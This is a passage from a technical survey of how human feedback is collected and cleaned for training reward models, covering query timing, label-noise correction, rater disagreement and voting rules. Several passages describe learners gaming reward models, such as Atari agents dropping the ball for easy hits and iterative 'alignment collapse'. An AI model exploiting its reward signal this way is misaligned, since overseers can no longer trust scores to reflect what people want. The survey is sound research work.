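The labeling rate falls to half of its initial value at 2 million frames, a quarter at 6 million and an eighth at 14 million. Each stretch between changes is twice as long as the one before and has half the rate, so each receives the same number of labels. With 700 labels and a run of 14 million frames, raters would answer 175 queries before training, then 175 in each of three stretches: the first 2 million frames, the next 4 million and the last 8 million.

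For the Atari games, the constant was 5 million frames. Only 500 of the 5,500 labels came from the untrained learner. The reward model trained on the latest 3,000 labels so that old labels would not outweigh new ones. With human raters, the schedule was approximate because contractors worked at uneven speeds. R4, a 2026 method that learns from ratings, also makes more of its queries early in training.

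Lee and colleagues compared a falling rate with the alternatives in their benchmark, B-Pref. Its four simulated tasks are making a two-legged and a four-legged body walk, and making a robot arm press a button and sweep an object into place. On the walking tasks, a learner's score is the true reward it earns divided by the true reward earned by a learner trained directly on that reward, so a score of 1 means that learning from comparisons worked just as well. On the arm tasks, the score is the success rate. Each flawed simulated rater has only one flaw, so experimenters can see how much damage each flaw does.

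The schedule test used an error-free rater and a learning method called PEBBLE. Before the first query, the learner practises producing varied behaviour, so that early queries are worth answering. Every time the reward model changes, PEBBLE rescores all of the learner's past experience, so that it does not learn from outdated scores. Lee and colleagues compared uniform, decaying and increasing schedules, giving each the same total number of queries and running each ten times. The decaying schedule started with twice as many queries per session as the uniform one, and the increasing schedule started with half as many.

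Neither the decaying nor the increasing schedule did much better than the uniform one in most tasks. All three kept asking throughout training, so the result does not contradict the 2017 ablation. It suggests that as long as labelling continues, moderate changes in the rate matter little, at least for a learning method that adapts well to new scores. The test also used an error-free rater, which judges close pairs late in training as reliably as easy pairs early on. People may judge close pairs less reliably, so timing might matter with them.

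### Asking when progress stalls

A fixed schedule uses labels even when the learner is improving by itself. SPARQ, a method described in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025), requests help only when progress stops. At every step, a program estimates whether the learner's performance has changed. It sends a query if performance has dropped by more than a set threshold or has not improved for a set number of steps, called the patience, provided that some of the query budget remains and a cooldown period has passed since the last query. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H recommend setting the patience to the length of one to two typical attempts at the task and adjusting the cooldown until queries arrive at the rate the budget allows.

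They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for and grasp a cube. The feedback was a corrective action, which replaced the learner's own, and not a rating. After 50,000 steps the results were:

| When the learner got help | Successful grasps | Budget used | Return after query costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |
| At random steps | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
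| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |

SPARQ and asking at random both needed half as many queries as constant help. The experiment therefore shows that much of the constant help was unnecessary, but does not show that stalls are the right moments to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H attribute the good result of random asking to the simple task, in which help is useful at almost any time. They see SPARQ's advantage as its steady rate of queries, which avoids bursts that would tire a person.

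This idea is difficult to apply to reward models. The robot's progress was easy to measure by its distance from the cube. When raters' judgments are the only definition of success, the obvious measure of progress is the reward model's own score, which keeps rising when the learner exploits a loophole. In the frozen-model experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, a trigger that requested feedback when predicted reward stalled would have stayed off while the game score collapsed.

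### How laboratories have timed their rounds

Companies that train language models have mostly collected labels in rounds. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic describes a cycle that can repeat indefinitely. Raters compare responses from the best learner so far, and engineers add these comparisons to the old ones, then train a new reward model and a new learner. Because reinforcement learning makes a learner's responses less varied, Anthropic showed raters responses from several versions at once. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and Meta typically repeated the cycle every week.

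*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Meta also kept 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets in the training data throughout. Later batches were generally larger, because Meta hired more raters and the existing ones got faster. The rate of collection therefore rose over time, whereas Christiano and colleagues had chosen a falling rate for their games and robots.

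Raters also find it harder to label pairs collected late in training. As Meta's learner improved, the share of pairs that raters called nearly equal or could not decide between rose sharply. Anthropic's final reward model correctly predicted raters' choices for 74 per cent of pairs from early models, 70 per cent from the best-of-several responses and 67 per cent from later learners. On-policy collection therefore gives raters more close calls as training goes on, much as active selection does.

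Recent accounts still describe collecting feedback in rounds. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that training from human feedback is rarely a single pass in production, and that teams keep updating labels, test prompts, safety policies and reward models. According to Lambert, the two main difficulties with preference data are that labels need to be on-policy and that collecting them is costly and complex. Companies that supply raters often deliver labels in weekly batches, for instance over a six-week contract. The first weeks go into calibrating the raters, and the last weeks can be wasted if the labels are for versions of the learner that the team no longer trusts.

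### The case for fewer rounds

Adding rounds increases computing time, even if the total number of labels stays the same. Suppose engineers can collect 20,000 labels and train each new reward model on everything collected so far. With a single batch, they train one reward model on 20,000 labels. With four rounds of 5,000, the reward models train on 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 labels, or 50,000 in total. With twenty rounds of 1,000, the total is 210,000. Training only on the newest labels would take less computing, but Wolf and colleagues found that keeping all of them worked best. The chatbot example shows one danger of discarding old labels, because a simple reward model trained only on 600-word answers would always score shorter answers higher.

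The learner also has to train again. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses large batches instead of an update after every answer because updating a language model takes a lot of compute. Continuing from the previous round's learner takes less compute than starting over, but in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, learners that had badly exploited one reward model failed to recover under the next. Going back to the starting version was safer but discarded the earlier training. The improvement from each round shrank after the third, and a small amount of exploitation remained after the fourth.

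Changing the reward model often can hurt the learner. Ackermann and colleagues got better results when they refitted the reward model every 100,000 training samples than every 50,000 or 25,000. Their reinforcement learning algorithm relies on a second network that predicts how much reward to expect. They restarted this network whenever the reward model changed, and they suspect that its poor early predictions misled the learner.

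Continuous collection is also hard to run. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports trouble with software, debugging and quality control, even though continuous collection gave its best summaries. When labelling, reward modelling and the learner's training all run together, a fault in one can spoil the others, and a careless rater's labels may reach the reward model before anyone checks them. A finished batch gives engineers time to remove bad labels. It also lets them compare two reward models trained on identical data. They cannot do this if each reward model produces a different learner and so different queries.

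More rounds may not even bring the reward model closer to what people want. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses how a learner can exploit a reward model's mistakes and fill the next round's data with the results. Retraining on those data can reinforce the mistakes, particularly when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. The paper's remedy is to penalise the learner for outputs that would push the next reward model towards overrating them. This prevented the collapse in small simulations and in a language model with a billion parameters. The proofs assume that the data always determine a single best reward model, which is not generally true of large neural networks, so it is unclear how often the collapse happens in practice.

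### What would settle the best rate

A decisive experiment would vary only the number of feedback rounds, for example 1, 4, 16 and continuous collection, while holding the label budget, raters and computing time fixed. It would repeat each condition several times and have new judges compare the finished learners. It would also need learners that change at different speeds, because the comparison on style tasks suggests that a learner held close to its starting version may need only one batch of labels.

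A single team could use a cheaper measurement to decide how often to ask for new labels. It could freeze its reward model, keep training the learner, and at intervals ask raters to label a few hundred pairs of current outputs. It should then train a second reward model on the old labels plus some of the new ones, and compare how well the two models predict the remaining new labels. If the second model does clearly better, the frozen one is out of date. If they do equally well, another round can wait. A fall in the frozen model's accuracy would not be enough to justify a new round, because pairs get harder as the learner improves and any reward model would do worse on them.

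This check also uses labels. An accuracy of 70 per cent measured on 400 labels has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so a team looking for small declines would need larger samples. But the check relies on raters' judgments of current behaviour rather than the reward model's score, so it could trigger new queries even while a learner was raising that score by exploiting the reward model.

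## Treating inconsistent ratings as errors to be corrected

Some ratings will contradict others, however well engineers choose and time their queries. The simplest explanation is that a rater made a mistake. Many queries have a better answer that does not depend on taste, such as when one robot walks and the other falls over, or when one chatbot names the wrong president. A rater who picks the worse output may have pressed the wrong key, skimmed the text or not known the fact. Unless engineers correct for such labels, the reward model learns from them just as it learns from careful ones.

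This view covers more than questions of fact. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes an "evidence" model, in which a rater's answer is evidence about something that is true or false whoever is asked. One of its examples is a DeepMind project that asked raters whether a response broke particular rules, such as a ban on financial advice. Raters can misapply such rules. Labels can also contain errors when people want different things, since a person who wants short answers and clicks on the long one by accident has made a mistake by their own standard.

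Unreliable labels may do a lot of damage. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 20 to 40 per cent of the pairs in modern preference datasets may have corrupted or inconsistent labels, and a finding that 10 percentage points more label noise can lower a language model's win rate by tens of points. The estimates include pairs on which people simply disagree, so the share of real mistakes is probably lower.

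### When raters make mistakes

To correct errors, engineers need a model of when raters make them. The Bradley-Terry formula is one such model. It predicts that raters choose the worse output more often when the two outputs' scores are close. *SoliReward* (2025), a study of reward models for AI-generated video, gives a reason to expect this pattern: raters who must choose between two equally good videos break the tie arbitrarily.

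People also make mistakes that don't depend on the gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10 per cent of answers are random. A simpler model gives each rater a fixed *reliability*, which is the probability of answering correctly on any pair, such as 0.9. Most methods for combining votes start from this model.

The kind of error can matter more than the number of errors. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained learners directly on comparisons, without a reward model, and corrupted a quarter of the labels in different ways. Training collapsed when every label was equally likely to flip, but was barely affected when the errors fell mainly on close pairs or came from a bias towards the option shown first.

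If every label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the average signal shrinks by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, but the random variation around it does not shrink. Averaging out the errors then takes roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

times as many labels. That is about 1.6 times as many when 10 per cent of labels flip, 4 times at 25 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent. Errors on close pairs cost less because they leave the clear comparisons intact, and a habit of choosing the first option cancels out if the order is random.

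Close pairs are a problem when there is little else to learn from. In one of Yu's tests, an AI judge compared attempts at a simulated landing. Most early attempts failed in similar ways, and the judge did little better than chance at comparing them. Learners trained on its labels landed far less often than those trained on perfect labels.

### Six simulated raters

The simulated raters that Lee and colleagues built for B-Pref answer in these ways:

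| Simulated rater | How it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stoc | Picks at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle but flips one answer in ten |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the two rewards differ by less than a threshold |
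| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so a step ten before the end counts 35 per cent as much as the last |

Learners trained with either PEBBLE or an updated version of the 2017 system did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, the raters that give wrong answers. On the four-legged walking task, Skip and Equal worked better than Oracle. Oracle has to name a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, so its answer doesn't show that the difference is small, whereas a tie does.

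Stoc's errors fall mostly on close pairs, and errors of that kind did little harm in Yu's experiment. Lee and colleagues' results may differ because they chose pairs on which an ensemble disagreed, and they found that this kind of selection picks many near-ties. Real raters also have several flaws at once, so *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five B-Pref flaws to every query.

Ibarz and colleagues studied label errors in Atari games in 2018. Their human raters made mistakes on 5 to 10 per cent of queries. To measure the effect, the researchers made a simulated rater err at various rates. Errors at the human rate had little effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards are rare in that game, so few pairs of clips contain useful information, and a few wrong labels can probably outweigh the correct ones.

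Random mistakes explained only part of the gap between human and simulated raters. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human rater penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the learner became passive. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learner could gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced these behaviours.

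### Repeat labels or new queries

The obvious way to catch a slip is to ask someone else. If three raters are each right 75 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

With five raters, the combined rating is right about 90 per cent of the time. But using three raters instead of one triples the cost of labelling a pair, and the extra money could pay for one rater to label two more pairs.

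Labelling new pairs is usually better than collecting more labels on the same pair. If both answers to a query are equally likely to be correct beforehand, one label from a 75 per cent reliable rater carries 0.19 bits about the correct answer. Three labels on different pairs carry 0.57 bits in total, but three on the same pair carry only 0.45, because they partly repeat each other. A reward model also averages out errors across similar pairs, much as a vote does within one pair. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this with 300,000 simulated labels, of which 33.6 per cent differed from the error-free label. The results followed the same mathematical trend as with clean labels, though a little less closely. The paper's theory predicts that trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons.

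Extra labels do not fully make up for poor ones. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged walker on 500 labels, 30 per cent of them wrong, and it scored an average of 493. Doubling the number of labels raised the score to 741, but 500 labels with only 20 per cent errors gave 806. Taking the majority of three labels for each pair would reduce a 30 per cent error rate to about 22 per cent, but would require three times as many labels. To find out whether it is better to repeat labels or to label more pairs, researchers would have to compare three labels each on 500 pairs with one label each on 1,500.

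Having several raters label the same pair makes more sense when good pairs are scarce, or in a test set, where one wrong label can distort every model's score. It also shows which raters tend to disagree with the others.

### Estimating answers and reliability together

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. In 1979, the statisticians Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the correct answers and the raters' reliability at the same time.

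Suppose that a rater with a reliability of 0.9 prefers A, and two raters with a reliability of 0.6 prefer B. If A is correct, the first rater was right and the other two were wrong. If B is correct, it is the other way round. With equal odds beforehand,

$$P(A) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.144}{0.180} = 0.8$$

The majority chose B, but A is four times as likely to be correct. It would take six raters with a reliability of 0.6 to outweigh the one with a reliability of 0.9.

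In practice nobody knows the reliabilities in advance. The Dawid-Skene method finds them by alternating between two estimates:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at each answer.
2. Estimate each rater's reliability as the average probability that their answers were correct. On the pair above, the careful rater would get credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and the others for 0.2 each.
3. Use these reliabilities to recalculate the probability of each answer.
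4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method estimates reliability from how often raters agree. If three raters have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and their errors are independent, the first agrees with each of the others on 58 per cent of pairs, and the other two agree with each other on 52 per cent. The same percentages also fit a second solution, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, in which every rater is usually wrong. The method reaches the first solution because it starts from the majority vote, which assumes that most raters are right more often than not.

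The full method replaces the single reliability with a table for each rater, called a *confusion matrix*. The table can record, for example, that a rater calls many clear pairs ties. The probability that $t$ is the correct answer is then proportional to

$$\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common that answer is overall, $y_j$ is rater $j$'s answer, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives it when $t$ is correct. Every round fits the labels at least as well as the one before, but the method can stop at a solution that is only the best among similar ones.

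### A recent test on language models

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use the Dawid-Skene method in a system called RGPO. It infers whether each pair has a winner or is a tie, and drops the ties. It then weights the remaining pairs by how far the reliable raters agree. Let $s$ be 1 minus the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, leaving out votes for a tie. The pair's weight in training is

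$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\tanh\frac{s}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how steeply the weight rises with agreement. With $\lambda = 1$, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a 3-to-2 split between equally reliable raters gets 0.51. A disputed pair therefore still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues trained language models directly on the labels, without a reward model. One dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters. With DPO, a common training method, RGPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate from 35.6 to 38.3 per cent on a benchmark that corrects for answer length. On a benchmark of harder prompts, the Llama model's win rate rose from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent, but a Qwen model's fell from 78.2 to 77.1 per cent. The gains were largest where ordinary training had gone badly. A Llama model trained on the HelpSteer2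 dataset with another method, SimPO, won 12.3 per cent of comparisons without RGPO and 25.6 per cent with it, both below the 31.6 per cent it had won before any of this training.

Most of the improvement with DPO came from estimating reliability. The length-corrected win rate was 35.8 per cent without that step, almost the same as with no correction, and 37.5 per cent without the weights.

Part of RGPO's benefit may come from discarding pairs. It classed 29 per cent of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 per cent under a simple vote, so it trained on about 7,400 pairs instead of 9,200. Huang and colleagues also tried removing the pairs that raters said they were least confident about, but the win rate was only 36.1 per cent. A confident rater can still be in a minority, so removing the most disputed pairs would have been a closer comparison.

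The reliability scores should be interpreted cautiously. Some MultiPref raters scored below 0.4 because they had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the researchers treated each label's position in the list as if it were one rater. AI judges graded the final models, so a higher win rate is only indirect evidence that the corrected labels were right.

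### Finding mistakes without repeat labels

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there are no votes to compare. Developers can instead check each label against the reward model's prediction. Neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise unusual ones, so a label that strongly contradicts a partly trained model is suspect.

RIME (Cheng et al., 2024) applies this idea to simulated robots. It keeps labels that fit the reward model reasonably well, reverses those the model gives a probability below 0.1 per cent, and leaves out the rest. The standard for a reasonable fit is looser early in training and when the fit varies a lot, because even correct labels can look wrong when the learner starts doing something new. The reward model also gets some training before the first query, so that it does not begin by sorting labels at random.

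The researchers compared RIME with other kinds of noise-robust training on labels with 30 per cent errors. The walking scores are true rewards, and the other two columns give success rates:

| Training method | Two-legged walking | Four-legged walking | Pressing a button | Hammering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PEBBLE, no correction | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
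| Dropping the worst-fitting labels | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

*Label smoothing* trains the model towards a probability of 0.95 instead of 1 for every recorded choice. It barely helped here, and Lee and colleagues had also found it ineffective. It treats every label as equally uncertain, so it cannot separate the wrong ones from the rest. Methods that assess labels individually did better, although RIME's results varied widely between runs, especially on hammering.

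Cheng and colleagues also tried RIME with people. Five students who knew nothing about robotics gave 100 labels to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. Almost 40 per cent of the labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row. It is hard to know how many of those labels were mistakes, because the students were told only the goal and may have had other ideas about what makes a good backflip.

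RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, combines the model's prediction with an estimate of each rater's reliability. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability $p$ and the rater's reliability is $\eta$, the label is correct with probability

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

If $p$ is 0.5, the model gives both answers equal probability and $w$ equals the rater's reliability. If a rater with a reliability of 0.9 chooses an answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.05, $w$ falls to 0.32, and training pushes more strongly towards the opposite answer. The method sets each rater's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels and updates it during training.

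On MultiPref, RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate of a Llama model from 36.7 to 41.1 per cent, and that of a Mistral model from 28.8 to 31.8 per cent. The largest gain, from 28.5 to 35.5 per cent, came from a dataset without rater identities, where the researchers treated all labels as one rater's. That gain depended heavily on the starting value for reliability. The win rate was 35.5 per cent with a starting value of 0.9, but about 31 per cent with 0.75 or 0.99.

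Letting the model help judge its own training labels is also risky, because a model that starts out wrong will give a low $w$ to the labels that would have corrected it. Cao and colleagues did not see this with the well-trained models they started from, but they warn that it could happen with a badly misaligned one.

### Raters who are reliably wrong

Some raters make the same mistake every time. Someone who has misread the instructions and marks the worse clip on every query is as informative as a perfect rater, provided the engineers find out and reverse the answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving each rater a trust score, which works like the rationality parameter $\beta$ except that it can be negative. If the score is positive, the rater's answers count as given; if it is near zero, they hardly count; and if it is negative,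 they are reversed. The system learns the trust scores together with a single reward model that has to fit all the raters' answers, so raters never have to label the same pair.

In the main experiments, three of four simulated raters were reliable and the fourth tended to prefer the worse clip. A robot arm trained with trust scores swept an object into place about 85 per cent of the time. With RIME it succeeded about half as often, and with PEBBLE it hardly ever succeeded. RIME was not built for reversed raters, and the advantage of trust scores over RIME was smaller when the fourth rater answered at random. On a walking task with two reliable raters, two random ones and one reversed, the learner trained with trust scores reached about 950 and stayed there. With a Dawid-Skene error model attached to the same reward network, the learner levelled off at about 850, then fell to about 700 near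 the end of training.

The method needs reliable raters to outnumber reversed ones. It found the right direction of reward in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one reversed, but in none of 200 with one reliable and three reversed. Reversing every reward and every trust score leaves the predicted answers unchanged, so the labels fit both versions equally well. Because training starts with equal trust in everyone, the larger group determines which version the system learns.

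### When most raters share a bias

Many raters are unlikely to be reversed, but they can easily share a misconception. Suppose that raters are right 90 per cent of the time on ordinary pairs of responses, but that on one pair in five the worse response sounds so confident that only 30 per cent of raters choose the better one. A single rater is then right 78 per cent of the time overall, and a majority of three about 82 per cent. With a hundred raters the figure falls to 80 per cent, because the majority is now right on almost every ordinary pair and wrong on almost every misleading one.

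Reliability weighting can make labels even less accurate when confident responses mislead most raters. If the same few raters judge these responses correctly each time, they keep contradicting the majority, and the Dawid-Skene method lowers its estimate of their reliability. Methods that check labels against the reward model, such as RIME, have a similar problem. Once the model has learned to favour confident responses, RIME may discard or reverse the correct labels.

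Questions with known answers provide an outside check. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to two AI classifiers of code comments. The agreement rate between two raters is not enough to determine how reliable each one is, so the study used 400 human labels to set its starting estimates. Its formula still multiplies the two classifiers' error rates as if their mistakes were independent. Two language models may well misread the same comment in the same way, and the method would then treat their agreement as evidence that the label is correct. Questions with known answers can also miss a bias if they do not include the kind of query on which it appears.

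The assumption that each pair has one correct answer is harder to check. Huang and colleagues write that their inferred preference is a statistical summary, not necessarily an objectively correct answer, but their calculation treats disagreement with it as unreliability. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters always prefer brief answers and 40 always prefer detailed ones. The Dawid-Skene method would rate the 60 as always right and the 40 as always wrong. A system using trust scores would give the 40 negative trust and count each of their ratings as a vote for the response they had rejected.

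Engineers can show raters some of the disputed pairs again and ask whether they stand by their answers. Raters who made a careless mistake will usually correct it. Those whose preferences differ will keep their answers, and so will those who are mistaken about a fact, unless engineers also give them a way to check it.

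## Treating disagreement between raters as information

Raters who stand by conflicting answers may want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Its developers ask users which answers they find more helpful. Most users come from well-off families and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to answers that mention it. The students who need the grant then stop hearing about it, even though no rater made a mistake.

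Suppose that reading about the grant lowers satisfaction by 1 point for each of 80 well-off students and raises it by 20 points for each of 20 poorer ones. Students gain 3.2 points on average, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80 per cent of its comparisons. More labels would not help, because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that no algorithm can always recover the average of two raters' rewards from their pooled comparisons, even with only two responses and unlimited labels.

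Raters often disagree on questions of value. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) trained a classifier on a dataset of 107,620 social media comments in which raters disagreed with each other 35.9 per cent of the time about whether a comment was toxic. Some of those disagreements are mistakes, but *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined two sets of repeated human ratings and found that conflicting ratings often form clusters or gather at opposite ends of the scale. Careless errors would more often scatter the ratings around a shared average.

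### The voting rule inside a reward model

A reward model trained on everyone's labels has to combine them somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders options by their average success against all the others. Fitting stops when no change to a score would make the labels more likely. In the Bradley-Terry model, this happens when every response $i$ satisfies

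$$\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij}$$

where $r_i$ is the response's score and $p_{ij}$ is the share of raters who prefer it to response $j$. The left side adds up the win rates that the model predicts, and it is larger for responses with higher scores. The scores must therefore put the responses in the order of their actual win rates.

Suppose that 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A:

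| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Fitted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 | −1.2 |

A beats both B and C with 60 per cent of the vote in each comparison, but B gets the highest score because every rater prefers it to C. The fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when 60 per cent prefer A.

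If the engineers remove C, A wins by 60 to 40. A also wins if they keep C but compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either of them with C. Active selection could easily do this, since A and B have the closest scores. The learner's target therefore depends on which candidates raters see and how often, even if no rater changes their mind.

All the raters place C directly below B, so C could be a slightly worse copy of B. Procaccia and colleagues studied the effect of copies by having a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions that mentioned romance scored highest at first, but those that mentioned art scored highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data. When the researchers gave less weight to descriptions that resembled others, adding the near-copies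 left the scores roughly the same.

Some people would still choose B because it is nobody's last choice, whereas A is the last choice of 40 per cent. But developers who use ordinary training have adopted the Borda count without deciding to, and it can give raters a reason to misstate their preferences. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs training losses that correspond to other voting rules, which would let developers choose a rule deliberately.

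The Borda count can also ignore strong preferences, as in the Pell Grant example. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calculates how bad this can get. If satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula with rationality $\beta$, the best response provides at most

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

times the average satisfaction of the Borda winner. This limit is about 1.2 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 6.4 when $\beta$ is 5. Inconsistent raters do less damage here because, as in the work of Barnett and colleagues, their mistakes show how close two responses are.

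Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend ordinary training in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, showing that it respects majority preferences under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the key assumption is that only one rater judges each comparison, which is true of many datasets. But respecting majority preferences would not have helped the students who needed the Pell Grant.

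The Borda theorem assumes that engineers compare all pairs equally often, collect unlimited labels, and use a reward model that can give any response any score. A less flexible reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as voters, and construct cases in which one response is better on every principle but scores lower. This happens because the model cannot fit every comparison, and is influenced most by frequent comparisons and those between very different responses. For reward models whose scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, they prove that an idealised, evenly spread set of comparisons prevents this failure, although the scores can still contradict majorities. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead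 imposes unanimous and majority preferences as constraints on the scores.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, every response has a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

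where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. If A's mean is 1 point higher than B's and both spreads are 0.5, the model predicts that 92 per cent of raters prefer A. With spreads of 2, it predicts 64 per cent. A second version, called categorical, gives a separate probability to each of several fixed scores, so it can represent two opposed camps with nobody in between.

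The researchers tested both versions on Anthropic's public comparisons. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, but the reward models did not know which instruction applied to which pair. The test used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, and counted how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one:

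| Reward model | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, all labels, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, all labels, pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pessimistic score is the 1st percentile of the distribution. A reply that is helpful but harmful gets a wide distribution and so a low pessimistic score. With mean scores, the categorical model did worse than the ordinary one, so the improvement came from caution about disputed replies.

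The disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions, not from people with different values. *Diffusion Reward Models* provides more direct evidence by comparing predicted distributions with repeated human ratings. The predicted distributions more often had several peaks on items where raters disagreed strongly.

Comparisons alone may not determine the spread, because a gap of 0.25 with spreads of 0.5 predicts the same 64 per cent as a gap of 1 with spreads of 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses additional coarse labels of response quality to determine which is right. Even a correct distribution shows only how much raters disagree, and developers may also need to know who disagrees.

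### Juries of modelled raters

Gordon and colleagues predict each rater's answer separately. In their dataset, five people from a pool of 17,280 rated each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Their network combines three lists of numbers, which represent the comment, the rater and the rater's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation. The group list helps when a rater has labelled only a few comments. The rater's own list represents how that person differs from others in the same groups.

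On new comments, the network's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment, was off by 0.90, and a version of the network that used only raters' groups was off by 0.81. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, so information about a rater's demographic group is a poor substitute for information about the rater. The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups than others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, compared with 0.65 and 0.62 for the full network.

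A developer using the system specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system fills the seats at random with modelled raters who fit the description, predicts their ratings and takes the average. It does this for 100 juries and uses the median of their averages, which limits the effect of an unusual jury or a few bad predictions.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of them. On average, the share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters, and the juries reversed 13.6 per cent of the standard classifier's decisions. Pairs of raters disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time on comments where the decision was reversed and 37.2 per cent of the time on the others. Some reversals may be due to better predictions rather than the moderators' choice of jurors, because the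 comparison changed both.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, applies juries to chatbots. The jurors rank several possible responses and a voting rule picks the winner. Each juror's reward model is a weighted mix of a few shared ones:

$$r_n(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\,v_k(x)$$

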